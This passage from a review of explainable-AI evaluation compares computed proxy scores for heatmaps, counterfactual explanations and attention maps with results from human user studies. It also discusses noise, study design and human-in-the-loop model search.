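GradCAM raised average accuracy on the husky task from about 62 to 82 percent, while the control heatmaps did not help. Information about the classifier therefore helped on this task, unlike in the ImageNet experiment of Nguyen and colleagues. People can judge whether a label is right by looking at the bird, but they can't predict the output of a classifier that relies on the background unless they find out that it does.

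On ImageNet, no heatmap helped. The methods rank there in almost the reverse of their order on the husky task, with 13 of the 15 pairs swapped. The differences on ImageNet are small and may be due to chance, but a score that gives each method one fixed rank can't match the order on both tasks.

Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they tried predicted when heatmaps would be useful. Scores for how complex a heatmap is, or how hard it is to see which feature it points to, better predicted where the methods failed. On the husky task, knowing which part of the image the classifier used is enough, because that part is the background. When the heatmap covers the object, the location alone doesn't show which feature the classifier used. A deletion test can't reveal this problem, because removing the object changes the output whichever feature the classifier used.

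Testing one method on one dataset cost about 50 dollars, which is further evidence against the claim that user studies are always too expensive.

### Partly hidden faces

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021), Biessmann and Refiano ranked the pixels of ten photographs of faces with each of three attribution methods, then showed only the top 5 to 60 percent. Sixty-two people said whether each face was happy or angry. The computed score was based on how well a classifier recognized the emotion in the same partly hidden images.

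The methods ranked clearly by how much they helped people. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, helped most, followed by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and the plain gradient. The computed score did not separate the methods clearly, and the plain gradient sometimes scored best.

The classifier's poor accuracy may explain this result. A longer account of the experiment, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), reports the classifier's performance on all 114 happy and angry faces in the dataset. It recognized 67 percent of the happy faces and 47 percent of the angry ones, or about 59 percent overall. Always answering "happy" would have been right 61 percent of the time. If a classifier can hardly do a task, hiding pixels can't show which ones it needs, so the experiment is weak evidence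 against deletion tests in general.

The human task also measures how recognizable the remaining part of the face is, rather than how well people understand the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, people with Guided Backpropagation tended to give the same wrong answer more often than people with the other maps. Biessmann and Refiano regard this as a harmful bias, but it would count as a success in a simulation study because the participants' answers matched the classifier's.

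Another 2021 study, by Biessmann and Treu, instead tested whether people can tell if an explanation comes from a person or an AI system, according to *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022). A human-like explanation may or may not help people predict what the system will do.

### Counterfactual explanations and combined scores

A combination of scores might predict people's judgments even if no single score does. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using counterfactual explanations such as "if this mushroom had no odor, the model would call it edible". They had 167 people rate 85 explanations for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Participants rated whether the model's output seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently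 detailed and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score.

They also calculated seven standard scores for each explanation, such as how many features it changes and how close the changed example is to real data. Only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the overall ratings (0.307). It compares the changed example's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

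These averages hide opposite results for different datasets. For mushrooms, several scores had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with people's ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. Their interpretation assumes that they reversed the rating scale before computing the correlations, since 1 was the best rating on the questionnaire. For obesity levels, the significant correlations were mostly positive, which suggests a preference for more comprehensive explanations. For heart disease, there was no clear pattern.

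Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average rating. The best type of prediction model had an average R² of −0.474, so its squared errors were 47 percent larger than those from always predicting the average. In the case they describe as representative, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, this type of model reached its best R² of 0.33 with three scores and did worse with more than four.

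Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the scores don't complement each other. But each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and the prediction models learned from 20 to 24 of them at a time. With so few examples and up to seven scores, a model can easily fit chance patterns. The study shows that combining scores isn't an easy solution, but a larger study might find a useful combination. Liedeker and colleagues also measured only people's opinions of the explanations, not how well people could use them.

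Schuff and colleagues found similarly weak relationships for systems that answer questions and select sentences from Wikipedia as explanations. Seventy-five crowd workers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most rank correlations between computed scores and human ratings were below 0.5, even though the artificial systems included extreme cases, such as random answers with random explanations, which make a high correlation easier to reach.

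They also found that the correlation between human ratings and the score used to rank systems on a public leaderboard fell from moderately positive to weak or even negative in later 12-month periods. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. This is plausible, but with only ten real systems, each period can include only a few, so a single unusual system could change the correlation considerably.

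### Attention maps and reaction times

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, showed people attention maps from a transformer. The classifier they used adds a marker to the start of each text and bases its output on the marker's vector. Their method, CLS-A, takes the attention from this marker to each word in the last layer and averages it over the h heads:

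importance of word w = (1/h) Σᵢ Aᵢ(marker, w)

where Aᵢ is the attention in head i. The participants, who all worked at one data science firm, each classified 100 texts. The computer shaded the words according to CLS-A, LIME, SHAP (another attribution method) or random numbers. One experiment was about whether film reviews were positive, and the other two were about film genres.

| | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
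|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, seconds per text | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| First genre task, seconds per text | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| Second genre task, seconds per text | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| First genre task, accuracy | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Second genre task, accuracy | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

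People were significantly faster with CLS-A than with random shading in two of the three experiments, by 6 and 12 percent, and slightly slower in the other. Bhan and colleagues conclude that CLS-A helps about as much as LIME and SHAP. These results are more favorable to attention than those of the student-model study with 30 crowd workers, in which random highlights ranked first, but neither study found a large effect.

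People could do this task without understanding the classifier. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly, so participants who understood the text would also match the classifier's output. Faster answers show that the shading was plausible, in that it drew attention to useful words. The participants might still have been unable to predict the classifier's mistakes.

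Bhan and colleagues did not compare these results with a computed score. Someone could calculate comprehensiveness for the same four kinds of shading, but with so few, its ranking could match the human ranking by chance. The human ranking also differs between the three tasks, so the score would have to predict those differences.

### Three explanations for a low correlation

A low correlation between a proxy and people's results can mean that the proxy is invalid, that the human measure is noisy, or that the proxy measures something the human task doesn't require.

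Noise lowers correlations in a predictable way. If a computed score has no random error of its own, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

where R is the reliability of the human measure, the share of its variation that is not due to chance. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the 161 people in the ImageNet experiment each judged 30 images, divided among five groups and 450 images. That comes to about two answers per image and explanation, so people's accuracy on an image was usually 0, 50 or 100 percent.

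Suppose the true accuracy for different images averages 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true variance is 0.20², or 0.04, and having only two answers per image adds a random variance of (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.04)/2, or about 0.074. R is then 0.04/0.114, or 0.35, and its square root is 0.59, so a perfect proxy would reach a correlation of only 0.59. The correlation of 0.22 for GradCAM would correspond to a true correlation of 0.37, and one of 0.07 to 0.12. Noise could therefore hide a moderate relationship, but probably not a strong one.

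A researcher can estimate R by randomly splitting the participants into two groups and comparing their results. If the groups agree closely with each other but not with the proxy, noise isn't the main problem. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of written explanations in which the best of 11 computed scores correlated with human ratings at 0.39, while two different human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82. Both ratings may partly reflect a general impression of each explanation, but they were clearly not random.

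A proxy can also be valid but measure something the human task doesn't require. IoU measures whether a heatmap finds an object, which is of little use to someone who can already see the object. Deletion tests measure faithfulness, and if models and people rely on different words, we would expect the near-zero correlation between faithfulness and human highlights on e-SNLI. Researchers can check for this by changing the human task to require what the proxy measures, for example by asking people to predict what a model will do after a highlighted word is replaced. In Colin and colleagues' results, GradCAM was the best method for one classifier and the worst for another, which shows how much the task matters.

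A proxy is probably invalid if it fails on a suitable task with reliable human results. The number of features that a counterfactual explanation changes may be one such proxy. Researchers use it because they assume that people prefer explanations with few changes. People's ratings fit this assumption on the mushroom dataset but not on the obesity dataset, though 30 explanations per dataset are too few to be sure.

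### What a validation study of attention maps would need

The human task should be counterfactual simulation on inputs where the model's answer is hard to guess from the input alone. Otherwise, participants can succeed by reading the text or looking at the picture. The sample should include many of the model's mistakes, as in the study with 30 crowd workers.

The study would also need about 29 different maps to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The maps could come from different networks, layers, heads and training methods, and they should cover the whole range of the proxy. For Total Length of Transition, that means using networks with similar accuracy but very different scores. If all the maps came from one network, the study couldn't show whether the score is a good way to compare networks.

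With 400 predictions per map, 29 maps would take 11,600 predictions, or about 64 hours at 20 seconds each. At 15 dollars an hour, that would cost about 970 dollars, not counting training and participants who fail the attention checks. Each map's accuracy would still have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points across maps, this noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to an observed correlation of about 0.5. Each participant should see only one kind of map, so that what they learn from one doesn't affect their results with another, but differences between participants would then add more noise.

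Some participants should see no map, random highlights or a map made without the model. If they do as well as participants who see the attention map, the task doesn't measure what attention contributes. The researchers should also publish the proxy's predicted ranking before they collect answers, and test it on a second type of data. Language models can't replace the participants in such a study because they "can bypass explanations", as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states.

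### Using people in the search for a model

Researchers who have no valid proxy can still avoid testing every model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, describe a search that asks people about only a few models:

1. Train several hundred models and keep the ones that are accurate enough.
2. Ask people to predict one model's outputs for a few inputs, and measure how long they take. Shorter times count as more interpretable.
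3. Estimate the response times for the untested models from their similarity to the tested ones.
4. Test the model with the lowest value of μ − κσ next, and repeat.

Here μ is the estimated response time, σ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and κ controls how much the uncertainty counts. Lage and colleagues set κ to 1. A model with an estimated time of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 2 then has a value of 18. Another with an estimate of 22 seconds and an uncertainty of 6 has a lower value, 16, so people test it next because it might be much faster.

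Lage and colleagues first ran simulations with four proxies, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree and the number of features it uses. They treated one proxy as the true measure of interpretability and searched for the best model with another. Ranking models by the wrong proxy sometimes put the best one far down the list. Calculating the right proxy on a small sample of inputs could give better results than calculating the wrong one on all 1,000.

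This supports using a few human measurements instead of an unvalidated score, but the simulations involved no people. The small samples differed only in which inputs they included, whereas real response times also vary between people. In a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, this variation was too large for the search to be cost-effective.

Lage and colleagues recruited machine learning researchers, who each worked through all the models in a search. Their response times fell over ten rounds, by more than practice seemed to explain. Each participant answered eight questions per model, or 80 in total, whereas testing all 500 decision trees trained for each dataset would have required 4,000. The search arrived at trees with few nodes and short paths on mushroom data, but at trees that used few features on census data, so neither proxy alone would have led to both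 results.

The same search could compare networks with different attention maps, but it would have to measure how accurately people predict a network's output instead of how quickly. Anyone who follows the branches of a decision tree correctly arrives at its output, so trees differ mainly in how long this takes. An attention map has no such steps to follow, and people can answer quickly and be wrong. The search would also need a measure of how similar two networks are, which could be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention maps for the same inputs, even if that divergence doesn't measure interpretability.
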